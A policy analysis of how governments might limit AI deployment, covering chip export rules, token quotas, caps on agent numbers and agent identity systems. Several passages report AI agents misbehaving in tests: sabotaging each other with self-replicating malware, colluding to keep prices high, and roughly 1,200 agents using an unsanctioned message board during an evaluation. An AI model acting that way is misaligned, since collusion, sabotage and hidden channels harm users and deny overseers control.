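A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting a little computing power in each of many data centres. To prevent this, the rule adds up the computing power in linked data centres. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, spread work among themselves and copy data so that they function as a single unit. The link can be purely digital, and the data centres can be far apart.

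This definition works well for training, but a company can split inference among suppliers as easily as it can under identity checks. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, put copies of its model at every site, and direct each user to the least busy one. It would have 7,000 chips, about nine times the threshold. The sites would arguably be linked, because the company was balancing work between them, but only the company would know this. A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. BIS expects suppliers to investigate their customers' ownership, but even a careful supplier can't see what is running in a competitor's data centre.

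Splitting does become awkward for very large users. Keeping all of the reported 670,000 H100-equivalents below the threshold would take almost 900 unlinked sites.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. Suppose a Singaporean data centre buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, then loses those customers and rents the chips to a Chinese AI company. The chips haven't moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the data centre needs a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into foreign-made servers doesn't remove the requirement, because BIS has ruled out its usual exception for foreign products with a small share of American content.

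Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat mostly concerns future chip orders, since BIS can't easily take back chips already running. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable". Companies can submit objections until 19 January 2027.

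The most obvious gap is inside the United States. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so nobody needs an export licence.

### When the customer buys tokens

Many companies use AI without renting chips, by sending text to someone else's model through a programming interface and paying for the tokens. It is hard to say whether the November rule covers a Chinese company that does this.

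BIS's wording favours a broad reading. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and someone who buys tokens benefits from the chips that generate them. But BIS has long held that foreigners who use software on an American server without downloading it do not receive an export. Wiley's lawyers think the new rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

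Even under the broad reading, someone would have to convert tokens into TPP. At the speed of the DeepSeek R1 test described earlier, 200 GB300s produce about 62 billion tokens a day, so a customer buying that many tokens would in effect be using the full 12,000,000 TPP. With a smaller model or slower responses, the same number of tokens might need far fewer chips. Customers also normally share chips with thousands of others. A provider could estimate each customer's share from its token counts, but BIS would have to specify how.

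If the rule doesn't cover token sales, a Chinese company could replace its rented chips with a contract for the same amount of inference from the same data centre. It would lose some control over the model and couldn't train its own, but the scale of its deployment wouldn't necessarily shrink.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle part of this question. The Remote Access Security Act would write BIS's authority over remote access into the main American export control law. The House passed its version 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate's version is narrower. In early December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as upcoming legislation.

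The two versions disagree about which cloud services to include. Cloud companies usually distinguish three:

- Infrastructure as a service means renting the machines themselves. The customer installs its own software and runs what it likes.
- Platform as a service adds managed tools. The customer might choose a model and provide data, while the provider looks after the machines.
- Software as a service is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a model that customers reach through a programming interface.

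The Senate text covers only infrastructure. IAPS considers this too narrow because a company that couldn't rent bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends also covering services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The word "operate" would matter for deployment because it would probably cover a provider that runs an open-weight model on a customer's behalf.

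The House text appears to include software as well. That would cover the most inference, but it would give the government power over a very wide range of programs, most of which have nothing to do with AI. IAPS warns about this, especially if the law applied to every item under the export regulations instead of only those on the control list. It also sees an advantage in addressing software explicitly, because Congress could then specify what BIS may and may not do about access to American models.

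A limit on training probably needs to cover only infrastructure and platforms, because nobody can train a frontier model through a chatbot. But a limit on deployment that left out software would exempt the form in which most customers buy AI.

### China's draft controls the model

China has proposed a different rule, which would control deploying a restricted AI model overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rule is part of draft export controls on 23 AI technologies that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy, adds in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance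 until the final list takes effect.

Under the draft, a customer in Brazil could use a restricted Chinese model as much as it liked, as long as the model stayed on servers in China. Installing the same model on servers in Brazil would require permission. The draft protects the model from theft and copying but doesn't limit how many tokens foreigners can buy.

It could still limit deployment indirectly. If a restricted model has to stay in China, all of its inference has to run there too, and the number of chips in China becomes the constraint. A Chinese developer that wanted to serve foreign customers from a large rented data centre in Malaysia might then need two licences, an American one for the chips and a Chinese one for the model. The two governments haven't coordinated these rules, but either could block the project.

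### Permission to release a model

China's domestic rules come closer to licensing deployment. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots for the general public. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could run a million agents internally without registering. Registration also doesn't stop a chatbot from growing from a thousand users to a hundred million.

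The EU's AI Act requires less. A developer whose model passes 10^25 training operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but doesn't need approval before releasing the model.

In 2026, the United States briefly required Anthropic to have a licence to export or transfer Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The Commerce Secretary informed Anthropic of the requirement by letter, and Anthropic shut down access. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

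This shows how quickly a government can stop the deployment of a model that only one company hosts. No inspector had to visit a data centre or count chips. If the model had been open-weight, people who had already downloaded the parameters could have kept running them.

The legal basis was weak, though. IAPS notes that the letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users, and that it referred to sending or taking the models out of the country. It was unclear whether this covered foreigners who used a model remotely while its weights stayed in the United States. Anthropic evidently assumed that it did. The November rule has since removed the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, so another attempt might face the same problem.

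The letter also stopped access and then restored it, with no level in between. A licence could in principle set a daily token limit and raise it as testing went well. Anthropic could have complied with such a limit fairly easily, because it counts the tokens in every request.

### Different customers, different access

AI companies already give some customers more access than others. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

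This is a private use-based licence, because the company reviews the applicant and the purpose and can withdraw access later. A government could take over the arrangement with little new technology, by setting the criteria for each tier or approving applicants itself.

However, the tiers limit what customers may do with the model, not how much they use it. A hospital approved for Mythos might run ten agents or ten thousand. Fable's safeguards examine what a customer asks for, so a very large number of harmless requests would pass. If the worry is scale itself, such as half a million copies looking for software flaws, each tier would also need a rate limit across all of a customer's accounts.

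### Waiting before AI helps build AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed restricting the use of AI models to help build their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in this way. The delay is meant to leave time to find problems in the model before it influences later ones. Amodei also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

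The wait would apply to work inside the lab, which identity checks on cloud customers don't cover. If a lab produced a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each model out of research for a third to a half of its time as the lab's best. After the wait, the lab could use as many copies as its chips could run. During the wait, it could use the same chips to serve customers or run an older model, so total inference might not fall.

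Lawmakers would have to define "help build". A model that designs a new training method is clearly helping, but it is less clear whether a model helps by fixing a bug in the lab's data storage, summarising a paper for a researcher or grading another model's answers. A narrow definition would let labs relabel a lot of research as routine engineering. A broad one could stop staff from using the new model for almost anything, including safety research that might reveal reasons to extend the wait.

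The phrase "much stronger" has a similar problem. A lab could release four modest improvements instead of one large one and claim that none triggered the wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this, if the government and the labs could agree on how to measure strength.

Checking compliance would be easier than defining it. The lab logs its own use of the model, and on-site evaluators could read a sample of the logs and interview staff. They would catch a lab that openly ignored the rule, but a lab that ran the model on a separate, unlogged cluster might go undetected for the 60 days it would need.

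### Can officials tell one use from another?

The best argument for use-based licences is that a chip cap treats every chip alike. It restricts a weather service as much as a company running a million hacking agents, and it doesn't cover anyone who rents chips. A use-based licence can exempt the weather service and cover renters, but only if regulators can distinguish one use from another.

The November rule already raises this problem by exempting commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that people see online. BIS exempts them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. A social media company may run its recommender and a large language model in the same data centre, on the same kind of chip. Both do inference for huge numbers of users, so methods that distinguish training from inference would not separate them. Companies can also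 use language models to make recommendations. A data centre operator would then have to decide whether its tenant's system counted as a recommender or a language model, and would probably rely on the tenant's own description.

Location and ownership are easier to check than how chips are used, and BIS relies on them heavily. But a company's headquarters is a crude guide to what it will do with its chips. The rule would restrict a Chinese company that used 1,000 H100s to translate novels, while a company based elsewhere could use the same chips for cyberattacks without needing this licence. A firm could also move its parent company to Singapore while keeping its staff and customers in China, which is one reason for BIS to want suppliers to look into indirect ownership and control.

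### Enforcement abroad

American officials have no general right to inspect a data centre in Malaysia, so the rule depends on suppliers and on pressure on foreign governments and companies. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It can also cut off individual companies by adding them to the Entity List, its export blacklist.

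The pressure seems to have had an effect already. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their NVIDIA chips. These reports, from the rule's first two weeks, show that companies are afraid of losing their supply, but it is too early to know whether Chinese companies will end up with less computing or just rent it somewhere else.

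This leverage exists because data centre operators want American chips. It would be much weaker against one that bought Chinese chips, and the United States could not use it to limit its own companies' deployment. Other countries have nothing comparable to withhold from American AI labs, although a few supply essential parts and machinery for making the chips.

### Who benefits from the rules

Licensing can also lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern has some basis, because Anthropic would be well placed to advise on what counts as a much stronger model, and a large lab can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor can't.

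The waiting period is a poor example of regulatory capture, though, because it would mostly slow the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and competitors could use the time to catch up. Risk assessments and outside testing are more likely to favour large companies, because small companies would have to pay as much for them as large ones. A threshold that exempts small developers would solve much of this problem.

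The American chip rules also favour American companies, which can bring chips into Malaysia or Brazil by filing reports, while local competitors have to apply for a licence and wait. The government has a financial interest in the sales it licenses to China, since Pillsbury notes that President Trump agreed to allow them in exchange for a 25% fee. An agency that is supposed to refuse dangerous exports may find that harder when the government earns money from every approval.

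## Could a rule limit the number of AI agents running at once?

A government could forbid anyone to run more than, say, 10,000 agents at once. Very few people have proposed anything like this, and the closest proposal lets whoever runs the agents choose the number. It is also unclear what such a rule would count. AI companies already limit how many tokens a customer may use per minute. Token use is much easier to measure than the number of agents and is probably a better basis for a limit.

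### The few existing proposals

*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution. The foundation's summary lists five areas for action, and none is a cap on the number of agents. They are agent IDs and registries, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

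Other proposals would regulate agents without limiting how many run at once. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal ceilings on how much agency a system may have, similar to emission standards. A million agents could comply with such a rule if each stayed below the ceiling. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, would set up certification, standard terms for delegating authority to agents, and ways to verify their identity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

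Three researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that unexpected behaviour may be containable when it comes from a few agents on separate tasks, and much harder to contain when many sets of agents interact. This comes close to a reason for a cap, but they recommend shared test environments and behavioural norms for agents, and do not propose a limit on the number of agents.

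The closest thing to an agent cap is a legal proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026). Every agent that creates another would have to register it at that moment. The company running the agents would write a replication policy stating how many copies an agent may make, how many generations of copies may follow, and what ceilings apply to the whole group. Software would check each new copy against the policy before creating it.

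The ceiling on the whole group matters most because copies multiply. If every agent may create ten others and the policy allows three generations, one agent can become 1,111 agents (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000). A fourth generation brings the total to 11,111.

But the company chooses these numbers itself, so it could set a ceiling of ten million and still comply. A legislature could set the ceiling instead. Even then, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, their scheme can't stop anyone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware it doesn't cover.

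### What counts as one agent?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes agency as a matter of degree, since there is no consensus definition of an agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) takes a more practical approach and defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model deciding which ones, how many and in what order. A chatbot that decides to run three web searches before answering arguably fits this definition. An agent can also delegate work to another agent, so the operator may not know in advance how many agents a task will involve.

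Published figures on agents sometimes count products rather than running copies. *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the AI Agent Index, a public database that covers 67 agents, but each could be running in any number of copies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes attaching identifiers to individual instances, which is closer to what a cap needs. Blycha and colleagues define an agent to include each copy and also "a system composed of several AI agents acting together". Under that definition, a company with one coordinating agent and 99 helpers could report one agent or 100.

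Counting agents can give a very different total from counting sessions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes assigning 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task, worked on it and merged the result into the shared code. A simple loop then started a new session for the next task. Over two weeks, the agents used nearly 2,000 sessions.

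| Unit | Count in the compiler project | How the count could change with the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Processes (the loops that keep agents going) | 16 | One loop could switch between several tasks |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 in total, about 16 at a time | Longer sessions would reduce the total |
| Loaded copies of the model | Unknown to the customer | The provider could serve more requests from each copy |
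| Accounts | One is enough | The customer could open more, or share one |

An operator could also get around a limit by using faster agents. Suppose a company has 100 jobs and may run only ten agents. If each agent works ten times as fast, the company can queue the jobs and finish as soon as it would with 100 slow agents. The SemiAnalysis figures described earlier show that a tenfold difference in speed is realistic, although the fast setting uses far more chip time per token.

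Subagents cause a different problem. In Anthropic's research tool, subagents explore different parts of a question in parallel and pass the important findings to a lead agent. A cap that covers only lead agents would not limit the number of subagents. If the cap covers subagents too, a developer can write one program that holds ten conversations with the model and call it a single agent, even though the model provider would receive much the same requests.

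A regulator also has to decide whether an agent counts as running while it waits for a test to finish or a website to load. If agents spend 80% of their time waiting, counting only those producing text at a given moment would give about 200 out of 1,000. Counting every unfinished task would include all 1,000, but also tasks that people had abandoned.

Even a perfect count of each company's agents would miss interactions between companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation controls every agent. A cap of 1,000 agents per organisation is best suited to such systems. It would still allow a market in which 500 companies each run 1,000 agents that trade with one another.

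### Rate limits as a working example

Companies that sell access to models limit requests and tokens, so they don't need to settle any of this. Anthropic's *Rate limits* caps the requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each customer organisation and each class of model. The allowance refills continuously, and the system refuses requests once a customer has used it up. Customers can split the allowance among as many agents as they like.

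Anthropic uses these limits to prevent abuse, manage capacity and share resources fairly among customers. They are not meant to hold down total deployment, and they have risen quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed a maximum of 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute for the Opus 4 models in the lowest tier. By November 2026, the lowest standard tier allowed 80 times as many requests (4,000) and 67 times as many input tokens (2 million) per minute for Opus 5.5. The highest standard tier allowed 13,000 requests and 10 million input tokens. According to Anthropic, customers can ask for more once they are using half of their current limit, and the largest negotiate their own terms.

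One of Anthropic's limits is closer to an agent count. Its managed agent service allows each organisation 300 requests per minute to create agents, sessions or the environments they run in. The number of sessions running at once is roughly the rate at which they are created multiplied by how long each one lasts. If every request started an hour-long session, 18,000 could run at once, unless another limit prevented it.

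### How many agents fit into a quota

The basic calculation is:

Concurrent agents = tokens allowed per minute ÷ tokens per minute per agent

The table applies this to Anthropic's limits on input tokens, for agents that each read 10,000 or 100,000 tokens per minute.

| Tier and model | Input tokens per minute | Agents at 10,000 each | Agents at 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier, Opus 4 models, October 2025 | 30,000 | 3 | None at full speed |
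| Start, Opus 5.5 | 2 million | 200 | 20 |
| Build, Opus 5.5 | 5 million | 500 | 50 |
| Scale, Fable 5 models | 4 million | 400 | 40 |
| Scale, Opus 5.5 | 10 million | 1,000 | 100 |

Carlini's compiler agents used fewer tokens per minute than the rates assumed in either column. They read 2 billion tokens in two weeks, an average of about 6,200 per agent per minute, so the largest quota in the table would be enough for about 1,600 such agents.

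Agents that write a lot can reach the output limit first. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5's speed as 52.8 tokens per second, or about 3,200 per minute. At that speed, the Scale tier's limit of 2 million output tokens per minute would support about 630 agents writing without a pause. Most agents pause, however, and the compiler agents averaged only about 430 output tokens per minute.

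The input quota also allows more input than its stated limit, because Anthropic normally doesn't count input reused from memory. If 80% of the input is reused, a limit of 10 million counted tokens per minute allows 50 million in total, enough for 5,000 agents using 10,000 each. The output limit would then allow each agent 400 output tokens per minute, close to what the compiler agents wrote. Most model classes also have separate quotas. A Scale tier customer that spread its agents across all the classes could use 84 million input tokens per minute, not counting reused input.

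Money runs out well before this. The Scale tier has a spending cap of $200,000 per month. Carlini's project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 for every million input tokens with output included. At that price, using the full 10 million tokens per minute costs $100 per minute and reaches the monthly cap in about 33 hours. The rate limit would let 1,600 compiler agents run at once, but the spending cap would pay for only about 75 of them running all month. (Prices vary by model, so this is a rough figure.)

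A regulator would probably need both a monthly quota and a per-minute quota. With only a monthly quota, a company could save up its allowance and run an enormous number of agents for a day, and with only a per-minute quota, it could run at the per-minute limit all year.

### Why tokens are the better unit

A token quota is harder to avoid than a cap on agents. An operator can change the number of agents by merging them, splitting them or running jobs one after another, but the work still requires about the same number of tokens. Providers already record the tokens in each request, so they could enforce a quota without deciding what counts as an agent.

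The number of tokens that groups of agents can use on a problem also seems to explain most of their success, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*.

A later experiment fits this explanation. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents that couldn't communicate found 21 using 6.5 million. But in the core code that both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. About half of the group's discoveries were in other parts of the code, where the separate agents hadn't been told to look.

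But the amount of work per token varies too. When the 45 agents ran on a different model, Opus 4.8, they found only 41 flaws, although the totals also depend on how long each group ran. A quota that treated all models equally would push customers towards the strongest one. Regulators could weight tokens by model and count output more heavily than input. Prices already roughly reflect these weights, so a spending cap would act as a crude weighted quota, but every price cut would loosen the cap.

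Some harms also don't grow with the number of tokens used. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for letting communities govern agents partly through their computing budgets, treats chatbots as a poor fit, in part because the harm they do isn't proportional to the computing they use. A single answer that helps someone make a weapon might take a few thousand tokens. No plausible quota would prevent that, nor would a cap on agents.

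### Do more agents do more?

A cap on the number of agents limits what AI can do only if larger groups can do more than smaller ones, and sometimes they can't. Carlini's 16 agents made good progress while they had many separate tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help. Carlini solved this by rewriting the test so that each agent worked on different files.

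Anthropic tested this more systematically by asking groups of agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the game fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models merged most of their changes even in groups of 80. A cap based on the older models' results would have been far too high for the newer ones.

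Groups small enough to be allowed under a limit of 1,000 agents, or even ten, can also do damage. In another of Anthropic's tests, three agents received conflicting instructions for the same piece of software. They sabotaged one another with self-replicating malware and locked accounts. In a pricing game, groups of three to eight agents colluded to keep prices up, even after the researchers removed their private channel.

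*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists seven risk factors, including network effects, information asymmetries and selection pressures. The number of agents isn't one of them, though having more agents could make several of them worse.

The number of agents probably matters most when many copies make the same mistake. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on an early version of the game, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. That was harmless, but in another test agents flooded a shared job queue by checking it up to 30 times per second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. Fewer agents would have helped, but the queue's operator could fix the problem more directly by limiting requests.

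Large numbers of agents can also overwhelm human supervision. Blycha and colleagues point out that each new agent can refer decisions to the person responsible, so a growing group may soon refer more than anyone can review. If a supervisor can properly review 30 decisions an hour and each agent refers one every two hours, the supervisor can handle 60 agents. This is a better argument for a cap than any based on output, but it supports only a limit per supervisor, and that limit would rise as agents learned to refer fewer decisions.

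### Agents inside the laboratories

Customer quotas don't apply to the agents that AI companies run for themselves. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Mathematicians had expected it to take years to translate the known proof into a form that a computer can check.

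Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, so they could choose what to prove next. The new software mattered more than any obvious change in the number of agents.

The project used about 6 billion output tokens, or about 379,000 per minute. That is slightly less than the 400,000 per minute that Anthropic allows its lowest standard tier for Opus 5.5. The internal model was roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, which has tighter limits, but a Scale customer using Fable could still produce tokens at more than twice the project's rate. A rate limit that easily accommodates an ordinary business customer would therefore allow this project too, although the lower tiers' spending caps would not.

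Anthropic's researchers also tried a much smaller version with three personal subscriptions. In three days, the agents formalised Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. They shared their work through Prove2Me, so the group wasn't bound by the limit on any single subscription.

Internal fleets can be much larger than this. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board during a July 2026 evaluation incident at OpenAI, according to a summary of an inquiry by the AI evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

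The law barely addresses how many agents a laboratory runs. Ansari cites legal research finding that the EU's AI Act covers systems deployed internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for inference inside a company. A legislature could extend a token quota to internal work, but the laboratory would be measuring its own use, so outsiders would need access to its records.

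Setting the quota's level would be harder. A quota for a whole laboratory has to include the agents its paying customers use, and the Fermat project would be a tiny share of that total. Internal research would therefore need its own quota, which a company could evade by describing its research agents' work as customer support or routine maintenance.

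## What would identity requirements for agents add?

When an agent books a flight or moves money, the companies it deals with can't see its operator's token quota or account records, and they may not know whom to call if something goes wrong. An identity requirement would make the agent carry a credential that leads back to someone responsible for it, as a number plate does for a car. This would make agents easier to trace and to refuse. It would reduce their number only if the rule also limited how many credentials each person could have and how many copies of an agent could share one.

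### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID as containing an identifier (a unique string) and attributes (any useful facts about the AI system). Each ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly a single chat session with a single user. Two people's sessions with the same model would have different IDs, which is useful if an attacker hijacks only one of them.

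The ID could name the deployer, the company that runs the model. Chan and colleagues also suggest including the model's system card (a document on its abilities and testing), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that even then, a trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

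The links between instances matter most when agents create other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent runs a telephone scam through sub-agents at several AI companies. The telephone company stores each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The police could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. A user could break the links by copying a conversation into a new session by hand, or by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue IDs.

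### One purchase from start to finish

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, show how permissions could work. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. Suppose a traveller wants an agent to buy a plane ticket:

1. The traveller logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token describing the traveller.
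2. The traveller registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, with an identifier and perhaps a list of its limitations.
3. The traveller signs a delegation token that lets the agent buy one ticket for up to $400 before Friday. This token contains digital fingerprints of the first two, so nobody can attach the permission to another person or agent.
4. The agent presents the tokens to an airline's website. The website checks the signatures, the fingerprints, the expiry date and whether the purchase fits the permission. It also checks that the traveller hasn't cancelled the token.
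5. The website sells the ticket and logs the purchase with the agent's identifier.
6. The traveller later sees the agent trying to book a second flight and revokes the delegation token. The next website that checks it refuses the agent.

Revoking an agent's token doesn't refund a ticket it has already bought or stop it from running. It also has no effect on a website that accepts tokens without checking whether they are still valid. To stop the agent, somebody has to tell the deployer, which can then find the instance by its ID and shut it down.

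The spending limit can also fail if several copies of the agent present the same token at once. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the money against a running total before it issues a single-use credential for the purchase. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, Loosemore (2026) adds that a service should set its own spending caps and ask the person to confirm anything unusual, because a hijacked agent may exceed its permission.

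### Standards and products

Most of the official standards work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) set out a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how organisations should identify and control agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In late October, NIST was still publishing general principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

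The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity in three sessions at its latest meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) says in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that much of the discussion wasn't new, since standards groups have worked on delegation, accountability and privacy for decades.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), standards groups have mostly chosen to treat agents as workloads (running programs) rather than users. A service can't recognise an agent by its behaviour, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. Some developers want a system built for agents. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) describes one designed for tens of billions of identities, which would be controlled by users.

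Payment companies have moved faster. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction through a signed mandate tied to its contents, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for agent checkout. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that NVIDIA has a platform that combines software controls on agents' identity and authority with optional hardware monitoring.

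These systems help with agents that identify themselves. Loosemore notes that some cloud agents now sign their traffic, while others work inside the customer's browser or app and may look like an ordinary logged-in customer on a website.

### Registers and disclosure laws

The broadest plans for registering agents are still drafts or statements of intent. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that China's cyberspace, planning and industry agencies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, say officials should "explore" registration platforms that manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers and certifications. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and apply measures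 such as filing requirements, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

In the United States, the AI AGENT Act would create a register at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agent providers would have to register and certify that they meet duties on privacy, security and data use. Their agents would also have to show websites valid authorisation, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the bill's sponsor. In exchange, platforms with at least 50 million American users would have to let agents act on those users' behalf (DLA Piper, 2026). The bill would probably increase the use of agents, because these platforms could no longer simply shut them out.

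Another bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). The EU's AI Act includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which system it is or who runs it.

Estonia has the most concrete plan for individuals. Its draft would let a person enter an "agent code" in a shared register so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The government first planned to allow companies to register and people to have several agents, but narrowed the first stage to one agent per person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that no ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, objected that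 a code alone wouldn't make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need to authenticate itself and sign documents about as securely as a person with a national ID card.

### What a signed tool call proves

Some model providers already sign part of what their agents produce. An agent works in steps, and the customer's software may send the model's earlier reasoning back to the provider with the next request. Anthropic signs this reasoning so that its servers can verify that Claude wrote it. Google does the same with its Gemini 3 models and also signs tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to use outside software. Gemini 3 Pro rejects requests that lack a required signature. Ansari found that OpenAI enforced only the format of tool calls, and that Amazon logged activity without signing each call.

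The signature is useful mainly to the provider. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent can't use the signature to verify which model made it. The signature also doesn't show who instructed the agent, whether that person had authority over the account, or whether the payment went through. Ansari thinks other providers could adopt the existing kind of signature within 6 to 12 months, but signatures that outsiders can verify would need further specification. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips has no provider to sign anything.

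A publicly verifiable signature proves only that the signer had the right key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that an ordinary key doesn't guarantee who is physically operating the agent or that the agent's code is unchanged. It proposes checking the operator's biometrics and using a cryptographic proof to show which program ran. This would make an identity harder to lend or steal, but checking the code wouldn't distinguish between a million copies of the same program.

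### How many agents can share one identity?

A register can undercount agents badly even if everyone on it is honest, because one entry may stand for many running copies.

| Type of identity | Running copies it could cover |
|---|---|
| Provider on the proposed FTC register | Every agent the provider runs |
| Estonian agent code | Any number, unless somebody checks for simultaneous use |
| Workload name | Every copy of a program, if the operator gives them all the same name |
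| Delegation token | Every copy that has the token and any key it requires |
| Instance ID | One session |

Only the instance ID comes close to counting agents, and the count is unreliable. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, regenerating a response creates a new instance, so a user who asks for five new versions of an answer adds five IDs while doing very little. Users could also merge or split agents to change the count, as they could under a cap on concurrent agents.

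Identity could become a real ceiling if a government limited both the credentials and the copies:

Maximum agents = verified people × credentials per person × copies per credential

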